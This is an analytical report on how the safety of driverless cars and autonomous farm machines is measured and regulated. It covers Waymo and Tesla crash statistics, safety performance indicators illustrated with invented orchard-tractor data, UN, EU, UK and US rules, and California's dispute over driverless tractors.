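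Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and plans to publish one when it has enough. Meanwhile, it cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a set of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle easily and a driverless car might not.

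### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then weight each small area by how much Waymo drives there, since busier areas have more crashes per mile.

Waymo's crash reduction relative to human drivers depends heavily on the city. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Excluding San Francisco lowers the reduction from 82% to about 73%, and in Los Angeles alone it is 65%.

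The benchmark is then corrected for unreported crashes, because Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while human drivers often don't call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that collects Waymo's reports, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 raises the benchmark by almost half. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo concedes that the 32% is a national estimate that may not fit particular cities, and that its uncertainty is hard to calculate.

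Neither choice could explain the whole result. Leaving out both San Francisco and the correction still gives a reduction of about 60%.

Researchers can also compare how often driverless cars and human drivers have crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflates. Records of these crashes are more reliable for both groups, because it is clear whether an airbag inflated and a crash violent enough to set one off is harder to hide than a minor injury. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer of these crashes, with no correction for under-reporting. Empty robotaxis can't explain this result in the way they might explain a lower number of injuries, since a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

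Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also use the same unit. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which its own car had no contact, because police data don't include vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo stops in an odd place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash isn't counted. The same rule applies to human drivers, but driverless cars may cause more or fewer such crashes, and these data can't show which.

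### Which human drivers?

The benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, in cars of all ages. A driverless car could beat this average and still be worse than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in its own testing, but can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also has no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

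Insurance records address part of this objection. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles, without relying on police reports. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes it, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

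Waymo took part in that study, but others have made their own comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The 68% reduction is compatible with the 82% figure because it isn't limited to injury crashes. Waymo's first large comparison also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80%) than in police-reported ones (55%). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

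Waymo supplies the mileage for its comparison with human drivers. If the company overstated it, all of its crash rates would look too low, but the mix of crash types would stay the same. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares this mix for driverless cars and human drivers, so it doesn't need mileage. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of injury crashes for human drivers and 8% for Waymo, while front-to-rear crashes make up 17% for human drivers and 48% for Waymo. The paper, which covers every company that files reports, finds differences in the same direction. It can't show that driverless cars crash less overall, but it makes it unlikely that wrong mileage explains the pattern in Waymo's results.

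Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each, so the 82% may not hold for the latest version. The record includes driving done with help from remote employees, whom the cars can contact for information in unusual situations.

### Closed lanes on Route 101

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's cars had entered a work zone before. A widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on November 11, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.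 The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that it will remain in effect until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then paused all freeway driving. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was its second freeway pause of the year. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which has no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

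The closure problem could not have shown up in the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. It also counts only crashes. Fortune reported Waymo's statement that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have been counted even if the comparison had included freeways.

A low average can also hide a serious hazard. Suppose that closures make up one mile in every 100,000, and that inside them a driverless car has injury crashes at 1,000 times the average human rate, or 3,770 per million miles. This adds only 3,770/100,000, or about 0.04, to the car's overall rate. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and its reduction from the human average would fall from 82% to 81%. Yet the cars would have an injury crash for every 265 miles they drove through closures,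 and road workers would be the most likely victims.

Waymo's cars can prevent hundreds of injury crashes at intersections and still be unfit to drive near a road crew. Most of the people they protect at intersections are not the workers they endanger. A regulator can act on the danger to road crews without waiting for the average crash rate to rise.

Measuring this hazard would require dividing the number of closures that Waymo's cars entered by the number they came upon. Three entries would be alarming if the cars had come upon five closures, but a much smaller problem if they had come upon 50,000. Even then, the three entries were probably not independent failures, since the cars presumably run the same software.

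### Tesla's figures for a supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives by itself in many situations, but a human driver has to pay attention and remains responsible, so its safety record also reflects the driver. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, where EU countries may vote on December 15 on whether to approve it, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

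The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands in April 2026. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with FSD. RDW compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, had its own experts review Tesla's statistics, and concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems.

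Comparing new Teslas with new Teslas is sensible, but RDW hasn't published the crash counts, the test results or the size of the difference. It reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometers with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the 3/*T* rule, that would rule out a rate above one such incident per 8 million kilometers. Without a definition of "relevant", an outsider can't tell whether the claim is about deaths, injuries or minor damage.

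In its own statistics, Tesla broke several of the rules for building a benchmark. *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, a Reuters report by Kirkham and Mannes, describes a presentation in which Tesla told Swedish officials that its cars using FSD travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Tesla counted only crashes with an inflated airbag for its own cars, but compared them with an American rate that included much milder crashes. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles but only 1.61 airbag crashes, so a car as safe as a human driver would appear 2.3 times safer if someone compared its airbag crashes with human injury crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

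NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denies Tesla gave it misleading data and says it doesn't rely on marketing claims or external statistics. The Norwegian road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch material, told drivers that Tesla's website makes the cars look safer than those data do. This suggests that the regulators' data are more reliable than the website's, but the public can read only the website.

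In September Tesla released part of the evidence: a safety dashboard that it said it had shared with EU regulators in April, and new figures from five European countries. The new figures cover more than 100 million kilometers between April and August, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Cars using FSD had 12 collisions and manually driven Teslas had 627. Tesla said the collision rate was 4.1 times lower with FSD.

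Manual driving had 52 times as many collisions as FSD, so a simple comparison of rates gives a ratio of 4.1 only if people drove almost 13 times as far manually as with FSD. Reuters didn't report the two distances separately. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 2.3 to 7.9. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on easy roads and take over when traffic gets difficult, FSD will have a lower collision rate even if it drives no better than they do. Splitting highways from other roads, as Tesla did, removes only some of this bias.

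### What outsiders need

An outsider checking a figure such as "82% fewer" or "4.1 times fewer" needs the number of events, the rule for counting them, and the distance driven by the driverless cars and by the drivers they are compared with, broken down by place and type of road. A list of the individual crashes is just as important, because the outsider can search it for crashes that the company left out or put in the wrong category.

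Waymo supplies most of this data in four files that anyone can download. According to Waymo (2025), they contain miles by location, crashes with their federal report numbers, crash totals with the benchmark comparison, and the local data behind the benchmark. Researchers can use the report numbers to match each crash to its report in NHTSA's database. The data still depend on the government's reporting form. NHTSA removed the form's zip code field in June 2025 and restored it that September, which left a gap in the crash location data.

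The files are less useful for finding the next problem like the closed lane. To do that, outsiders would need records of near misses, traffic violations and requests for remote help, with the software version in each case. For a supervised system, they would also need a record of every time the driver took over and what happened in the next few seconds.

Tesla discloses much less about individual crashes. In the United States it asks regulators to redact basic details of every crash involving its driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped, so the reports don't show whether the same fault made both cars stop.

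### Trade secrets

The main reason for secrecy is commercial. Manufacturers give RDW sensitive information when they apply for approval, and the authority says the law limits what it can release. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany and Norway, also cited trade secrets when they declined to release FSD data, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Tesla had pressed for secrecy from the start. In April 2025 one of its employees asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and withheld further information until this was clear. RDW says it decides for itself what to protect.

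ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, general manager of the Dutch regulator RDW, as saying "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". Outsiders have some reason to want more than his assurance, because Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. This doesn't show that RDW gave in, and RDW could most easily dispel the suspicion by publishing its test results.

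Oliver Carsten studies transport safety at the University of Leeds and has helped to write European rules on automated driving. He sees no reason why the details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance couldn't be public. ETSC adds that other regulators and manufacturers can learn from a crash only if investigators publish what they find.

The critics have the better argument about results. A manufacturer can reasonably protect its source code, its training data and perhaps its raw camera recordings, because a competitor could copy from them. It's hard to see what a competitor could copy from a count of collisions and the distance driven, and Waymo still competes even though it publishes both. RDW hasn't explained how its test results would reveal a secret.

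Raw recordings are a harder case, since an outsider may need them to judge whether a car braked for a pedestrian or a shadow. Dudley Curtis of ETSC suggests that Tesla give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify. The researcher could sign a confidentiality agreement covering the recordings, as long as the researcher could still publish the result.

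## How can operating data correct a safety case, and what do regulators require?

Some claims in a safety case are little better than guesses until the machine is in use. The manufacturer of the orchard tractor can test its brakes in advance but has to assume how people will stand, crouch and move around it at harvest. Safety performance indicators let the manufacturer keep checking such assumptions during operation.

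UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, each tied to a claim in the safety case. A figure that no claim depends on, such as acres mown per day, doesn't qualify. A breached threshold shows that the indicator's claim is false, but Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within its threshold.

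Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected emergency stops. Under UL 4600, a manufacturer may not rely on lagging indicators alone. Philip Koopman, one of the standard's main authors, gives indicators a large role in deciding when to launch. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) would let a company launch with less certainty about safety if it commits to stricter monitoring afterwards.

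### Five months in the orchard

Suppose a hundred orchard tractors each work about 100 hours a month, and a person comes near a tractor at most once every ten hours. The manufacturer wants no more than one contact with a person per 100,000 hours of work, so at most one encounter in 10,000 can be allowed to end in contact.

The tractor needs 2 meters to stop. A "late detection" is an encounter in which it first detects the person at a distance of less than 4 meters. The safety case claims that at most 1% of encounters involve a late detection, and that at most one late detection in 100 ends in contact. All other encounters end in a stop. The indicator for the first claim is the share of encounters that involve a late detection, and its threshold is 1%.

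| Month | Hours worked | Encounters | Late detections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,000 | 610 | 3 | 0.5% |
| June | 10,000 | 840 | 6 | 0.7% |
| July | 10,000 | 790 | 5 | 0.6% |
| August | 10,000 | 900 | 8 | 0.9% |
| September | 10,000 | 980 | 31 | 3.2% |

No tractor touched anyone in these invented data, but the September data contradict the first claim. If the true share of late detections were 1%, the chance of 31 or more in 980 encounters would be less than one in a million. The claim that the tractor detects people early enough to stop is no longer supported, and neither is the top claim about injuries.

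The manufacturer has to reduce the risk before it knows the cause. It could keep the tractors out of rows where people are picking, or halve their speed, which would more than halve their stopping distance. Ratiu and colleagues list similar responses for cars, from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. The manufacturer then examines the logs. If 24 of the 31 people were on ladders or crouching behind bins, it should stage those encounters on the test field, improve the detector and test again. Until the new version passes, the safety case can cover only work away from pickers.

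Simply raising the threshold to 4% would not repair the case, because the 1% came from the target for contacts. By the same calculation, a share of 4% would allow one contact every 25,000 hours, four times as many as the manufacturer had promised.

The choice of period matters too. Suppose the other seven months of the year add 3,000 encounters and 15 late detections. The annual share is then 68 out of 7,120, or just under 1%. A manufacturer that looked only at annual figures would not have noticed a problem.

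Small breaches are harder to interpret. If the true share is exactly 1%, a month with 1,000 encounters will have more than ten late detections about 42% of the time, so a breach by one or two events makes the claim doubtful but doesn't prove it false. Raising the alarm only at 16 late detections would cut false alarms to about one month in 20, but the manufacturer would then miss a doubling of the true share about one month in six. Accepting the extra false alarms seems better for a machine that can kill someone.

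### Why near misses matter

If one in 100 late detections ends in contact, then at September's rate the tractors would touch someone about once every 32,000 hours, and the fleet would have a 73% chance of finishing the month without a contact. A manufacturer that counted only injuries would probably have recorded none in five months and left the tractors working among the pickers.

A fleet of 1,000 tractors would have about three contacts in the same month, and a monthly review would come too late to prevent them. Warnings accumulate faster in a larger fleet, but the first injury also happens sooner, so the manufacturer has to review the data more often as the fleet grows.

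All this assumes that near misses are related to injuries. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of this idea on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. The time left before a collision would do so 83.2% of the time.

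That is encouraging for cars, but recognizing a crash is easier than predicting how many crashes will follow from a given number of near misses. In the orchard, the prediction depends on the rate of one contact per 100 late detections. A picker on a ladder can't jump aside, so the true rate may be higher at harvest. UL 4600 recommends comparing the harm that leading indicators predict with the harm that occurs, and correcting the indicators if the two differ.

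The late-detection indicator also omits people the tractor never detected, because they leave no entry in its log. A tractor that detected nobody would therefore record no late detections. The manufacturer needs a second source of data, such as radio tags worn by the pickers for a few weeks or staff checks of a random sample of the video.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a tractor hits someone while every indicator for detection, stopping and faults is within its limits, the set of indicators is probably incomplete. This check is useful, but it works only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt.

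### Keeping the case valid after an update

Under UL 4600, a manufacturer must record which software version each piece of indicator data came from. Before an update, it must consider whether the indicators need to change.

Indicators suit software that changes often, because late detections, unlike injuries, are common enough to measure again for each version. If the true share of encounters with late detections is 0.5% for the new version, about 1,500 encounters would probably be enough to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, and the fleet has that many in six or seven weeks. But a version released in October won't be used in a harvest until the following September, so the manufacturer has to stage harvest encounters or keep the new version away from pickers until it has evidence.

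Researchers have tried to build this kind of revision into the safety case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a DARPA project in which developers enter provisional values that measurements from operation later replace. For the tractor, the measured 3.2% would replace the provisional 1% in September, and software would immediately recalculate the contact rate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a method intended to update confidence in the argument too. Replacing provisional values with measurements seems safer than updating confidence, given the problems Graydon and Holloway found with confidence scores.

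Regulators have not settled how much to check after each update. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a carmaker manages its AI, including its data, testing and model changes, so that authorities would not have to reapprove every updated model. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the UN's working papers. Approving every minor update would be slow and might delay safety fixes. But an audit of a company's procedures can't show that its latest detector still recognizes children, so regulators who rely on such audits should also require new indicator data for each version.

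*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that UL 4600 lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means. A company could therefore monitor faithfully against a threshold that nobody else would accept. Regulators can prevent this by setting the threshold themselves.

### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving, in two nearly identical versions. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties recognize each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

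Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 countries) object.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators expect results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Virtual testing tools must meet strict criteria for credibility (UN News, 2026). Regulators also check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it should have foreseen, and they audit its safety management. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them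 and report significant safety events.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This gives regulators a lot of discretion. Some of the text also still needs correcting, as Britain pointed out in September that the regulation contains requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa.

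The benchmark is the weakest part because nobody can calculate a crash rate for "competent and careful" drivers, just as Waymo could not calculate one for attentive drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would let manufacturers choose their own method of comparison, with no method presumed better than another. Two companies could then both claim to meet the benchmark using figures that can't be compared with each other.

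The reporting rules look more promising. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would clarify that reportable problems include performance limitations that affect a system's ability to drive within its operating domain and create an unreasonable risk. A limitation that causes a robotaxi to drive into a closed lane would probably be reportable, even if the robotaxi hits nobody.

### Europe's existing regulation

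The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of "unreasonable risk" and report data on its safety in service. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This benchmark is less ambitious than the UN's, but researchers can estimate it from crash records.

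Under a separate scheme for small series, companies may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that limit for self-parking cars, and adds tests for them. These cars are the road vehicles most like an orchard tractor, because they move slowly (no more than 30 km/h) through a limited area where people may appear from behind obstacles.

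Some of the tests would suit a farm. In one, as in the optional Japanese test for tractors, testers place an object close to the parked car, and the car must not set off. In another, testers put the object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. But eight successful stops, even if they were independent, would only rule out failure rates above about 31%. Approval authorities can ask for more tests and set the pass marks.

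The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A company whose cars can't detect toddlers could try to specify an object the size of a larger child. The authority would have grounds to refuse, because the regulation also requires the car to avoid every collision with a road user in its path.

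### Britain and the United States

Britain's Statement of Safety Principles is still a draft, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for it. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should become safer because of them. No manufacturer can show from its own records that roads have become safer, because that depends on which drivers the vehicles replace and how other road users react. The Act therefore requires the government to monitor how these vehicles perform.

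The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards. NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls like Waymo's. In January it asked which standards had become "vestigial" and could be removed, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

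The American vote for the UN rules doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the rules, but can decline if it gives its reasons. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and monitoring. The comment period runs until July 2027.

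NHTSA is also renewing its crash-reporting requirement, with changes meant to reduce paperwork and focus on critical information. If that means fewer reports of minor crashes, researchers will lose the closest thing to near misses in the federal data. The loss would matter more in America than in Europe because American regulators don't require a safety case.

### The law for work machines

None of these road rules was written for the orchard tractor. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and tractors are a separate vehicle category. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers many other work machines. Tractors also have their own EU approval law, Regulation 167/2013, so whether the Machinery Regulation covers a particular driverless tractor depends on how authorities classify it.

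| Rules | Argument before approval | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case and audited safety management | Simulation, track and road, with few fixed pass marks | Manufacturer monitors and reports significant events |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Scenario tests | Manufacturer reports data from service |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Authorization, guided by the safety principles | Left to more detailed rules | Government monitors general performance |
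| US federal rules | No safety case | General vehicle standards, no special test for automation | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical documents | Mostly left to technical standards | Machine keeps safety records for authorities |

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent testing organization to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny, Vock and colleagues interpret this phrase as covering only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a neural network that the manufacturer trains and freezes before installing it (*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, 2025).

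It is strange to draw the line at whether a detector keeps learning. A detector that does is harder to assess because it can change after the assessment, but a frozen detector can miss a crouching picker just as easily, and it will do so in the same way on every tractor in the fleet.

A frozen detector may still need an independent assessment if it protects people and no recognized European standard covers it. Whether such a standard exists also helps determine whether the detector counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Wolny and colleagues observe that a system's legal status could therefore depend on the standards committees' progress. They also find no argument in either law for why a machine that meets the requirements would be safe.

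A safety case could supply that argument, but Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed published example for AI in machinery. Adler and Klaes suggest that component suppliers provide assurance cases that machine builders can connect to their own. For instance, the supplier of a thermal camera might state that the camera detects people only if their clothing lets enough body heat through. The tractor's manufacturer would then have to restrict what pickers wear or show that the camera works with their rain gear. The manufacturer could also count late detections on wet days as an indicator of whether the assumption holds.

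Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check on request whether the machine conforms. If the records include every encounter, a manufacturer could calculate the late-detection share from them, but the regulation doesn't require that calculation.

### What six British bodies asked for

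Regulators of workplaces and hazardous sites will have to judge many autonomous machines that never use a public road. In September 2024 the University of Manchester invited six British bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation to a workshop on inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) groups the answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so readers can't tell which body gave which answer.

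The bodies wanted a safety case early in the design, with evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's task. The case should cover normal operation and failures, state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and show that the designers considered alternatives. They asked for simulation and physical tests, first in restricted areas and then more widely. They also wanted evidence that operators can intervene, that the robot can recover from malfunctions, and that the safety system is independent of the AI.

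The workshop's railway group said that trespassers may wander into a robot's path, and that people often handle trespassers better than robots do. Farms have the same problem.

The list is sensible, but it contains no numbers, so a manufacturer could satisfy every item with ten test runs or 30,000. It also mostly covers what a developer can prepare before launch and omits indicators from routine service, which may reflect the workshop's focus on early development. A regulator who adopted the list would still need to add thresholds and a duty to report breaches.

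### An experiment on the public?

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that authorities can't fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated car will behave on real roads. European Regulation 2022/1426 addresses this by limiting where the cars may drive, testing their overall behavior in scenarios, and relying on road tests and monitoring after approval. Eriksson objects to this direction in regulation, arguing that it removes the boundary between testing and use, that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public become subjects of an experiment with no clear end.

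This is hard to dispute as a description, since no test fleet could measure a new car's death rate before approval. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, makes the point more mildly in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the UN rules a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

Koopman and Wagner draw a different conclusion from the same shortage of data. They expect companies to decide on deployment before crash statistics can give high confidence. They would base the decision on careful engineering, a feasible amount of testing, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation. Waiting for certainty also carries a risk, since people go on driving in the meantime. If Waymo's comparison is roughly right, its cars have already avoided hundreds of injury crashes, which nobody could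 have known without letting them drive.

The two sides disagree more about what the company and the regulator owe to the people exposed than about the facts. Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to a robotaxi. A medical trial has a limited number of subjects, rules for stopping early and an independent committee that sees the results. Monitored deployment is much easier to defend with similar protections.

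Europe's limit of 1,500 vehicles a year restricts how many people a bad design can hurt, but still allows useful measurement. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the first 1,500 would cover 75 million miles annually, enough to detect a large difference from human drivers in injury rates, though not in death rates. The main thing missing is public reporting. When reports go only to an approval authority, pedestrians can't see how the vehicles are performing.

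In the orchard, the pickers would be the subjects, and they may find it hard to refuse if the farmer is also their employer. The manufacturer could begin with ten tractors, tell the pickers which rows the tractors are mowing, and agree in advance to stop work near people if late detections exceed 1%. But ten tractors would have only about 98 encounters in September, with three late detections, which is too few to confirm that the rate exceeds 1%. The manufacturer would have to either stop on weak evidence or stage harvest encounters with dummies beforehand, which is fairer to the pickers.

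## Why is there so little evidence on driverless tractors and other work machines?

California's workplace regulators have asked for evidence on driverless tractors since 2018 but have received hardly any. The state's documents show how this happened and that some of the causes have little to do with California.

The dispute is about one sentence in California's safety code, which requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), written for the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, traces the requirement to about 1960 and the present wording to 1977, though people usually call it a 1970s rule. A separate Standards Board, which writes the rules that Cal/OSHA enforces, reviewed this one in 1985 and left it unchanged. The rule exempts some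 machines that move at no more than 2 miles per hour with the controls within a worker's reach. Federal rules don't require an operator at the controls.

### The first petition

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the board to allow driverless farm machines, provided that farmers followed the manufacturer's instructions. Berg (2019), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, reports that Cal/OSHA asked AEM which crops and tasks the machines were for, where and for how long farmers had used them, and whether they had injured anyone. AEM supplied none of this information. It said that the data did not exist and that no existing machine complied with ISO's new standard for autonomous farm machinery.

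Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, who develops such machines at the University of California, Davis. He doubted that the sensors would reliably protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree, and said that avoiding people on foot "is not a solved problem". The agency told AEM to reapply with data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety, which no operating record can do, however long it is.

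The board's staff were more open to the idea. *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2019) recommended an advisory committee to work out what protections and reporting the machines would need. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) agreed that such a discussion "has merit", but denied the petition in May without convening a committee. Staff made the same recommendation in 2022, and the board ordered a committee in November 2024.

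### Monarch's trial

Meanwhile, Cal/OSHA had started planning a trial in January 2020 with Monarch Tractor, a California start-up whose 40-horsepower electric tractor detects people with cameras and a neural network. They took nineteen months to agree on the terms. On August 6, 2021, the agency approved a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule to test an alternative. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards in northern California for up to five years.

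The trial had three stages. In the first, which lasted at least 500 hours, a trained operator stayed on the tractor. The second lasted another 500 hours and included some work in every season. The operator could get off the tractor but had to stay on site with a live video feed and a remote stop. In the third, the operator would still monitor the video, but with fewer conditions. Any injury or close call would prevent the tractor from moving to the next stage.

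The tractor could travel at no more than 5 km/h and had to stop before anyone came within 7 feet. Workers had to wear reflective vests, and they could not lie down in the field or wear headphones while the tractor was working. Monarch could use the tractor for tasks such as mowing and spraying, but not for the harvest, and not on the slopes at one of the vineyards.

These precautions are sensible, but they limit what the trial could show. Vests make workers easier to see, and people lying down were among the hardest for NREC's orchard detectors to find. Even a perfect result would have supported a claim only about vineyard workers outside harvest who wore vests and never lay down, while the orchard tractor's manufacturer needs evidence about pickers who crouch and wear dark jackets.

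When Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial in February 2022, they found that the testers had removed the workers from the field. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to examine whether the tractor could avoid workers. In 2024 Cal/OSHA concluded that the trial had produced no data on safety around workers, because no workers were in the fields.

Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that Monarch blamed the terms of the trial. Jake Winters, its chief of staff, told the board that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when no employee would be present anyway, and that Cal/OSHA had barred workers from coming within 16 feet of the tractor. The 2021 approval letter contains no such ban, and gives 16 feet as the distance at which the tractor must start braking for someone. But Winters had a point about the tasks, since the letter leaves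 out the task that brings the most people into a vineyard.

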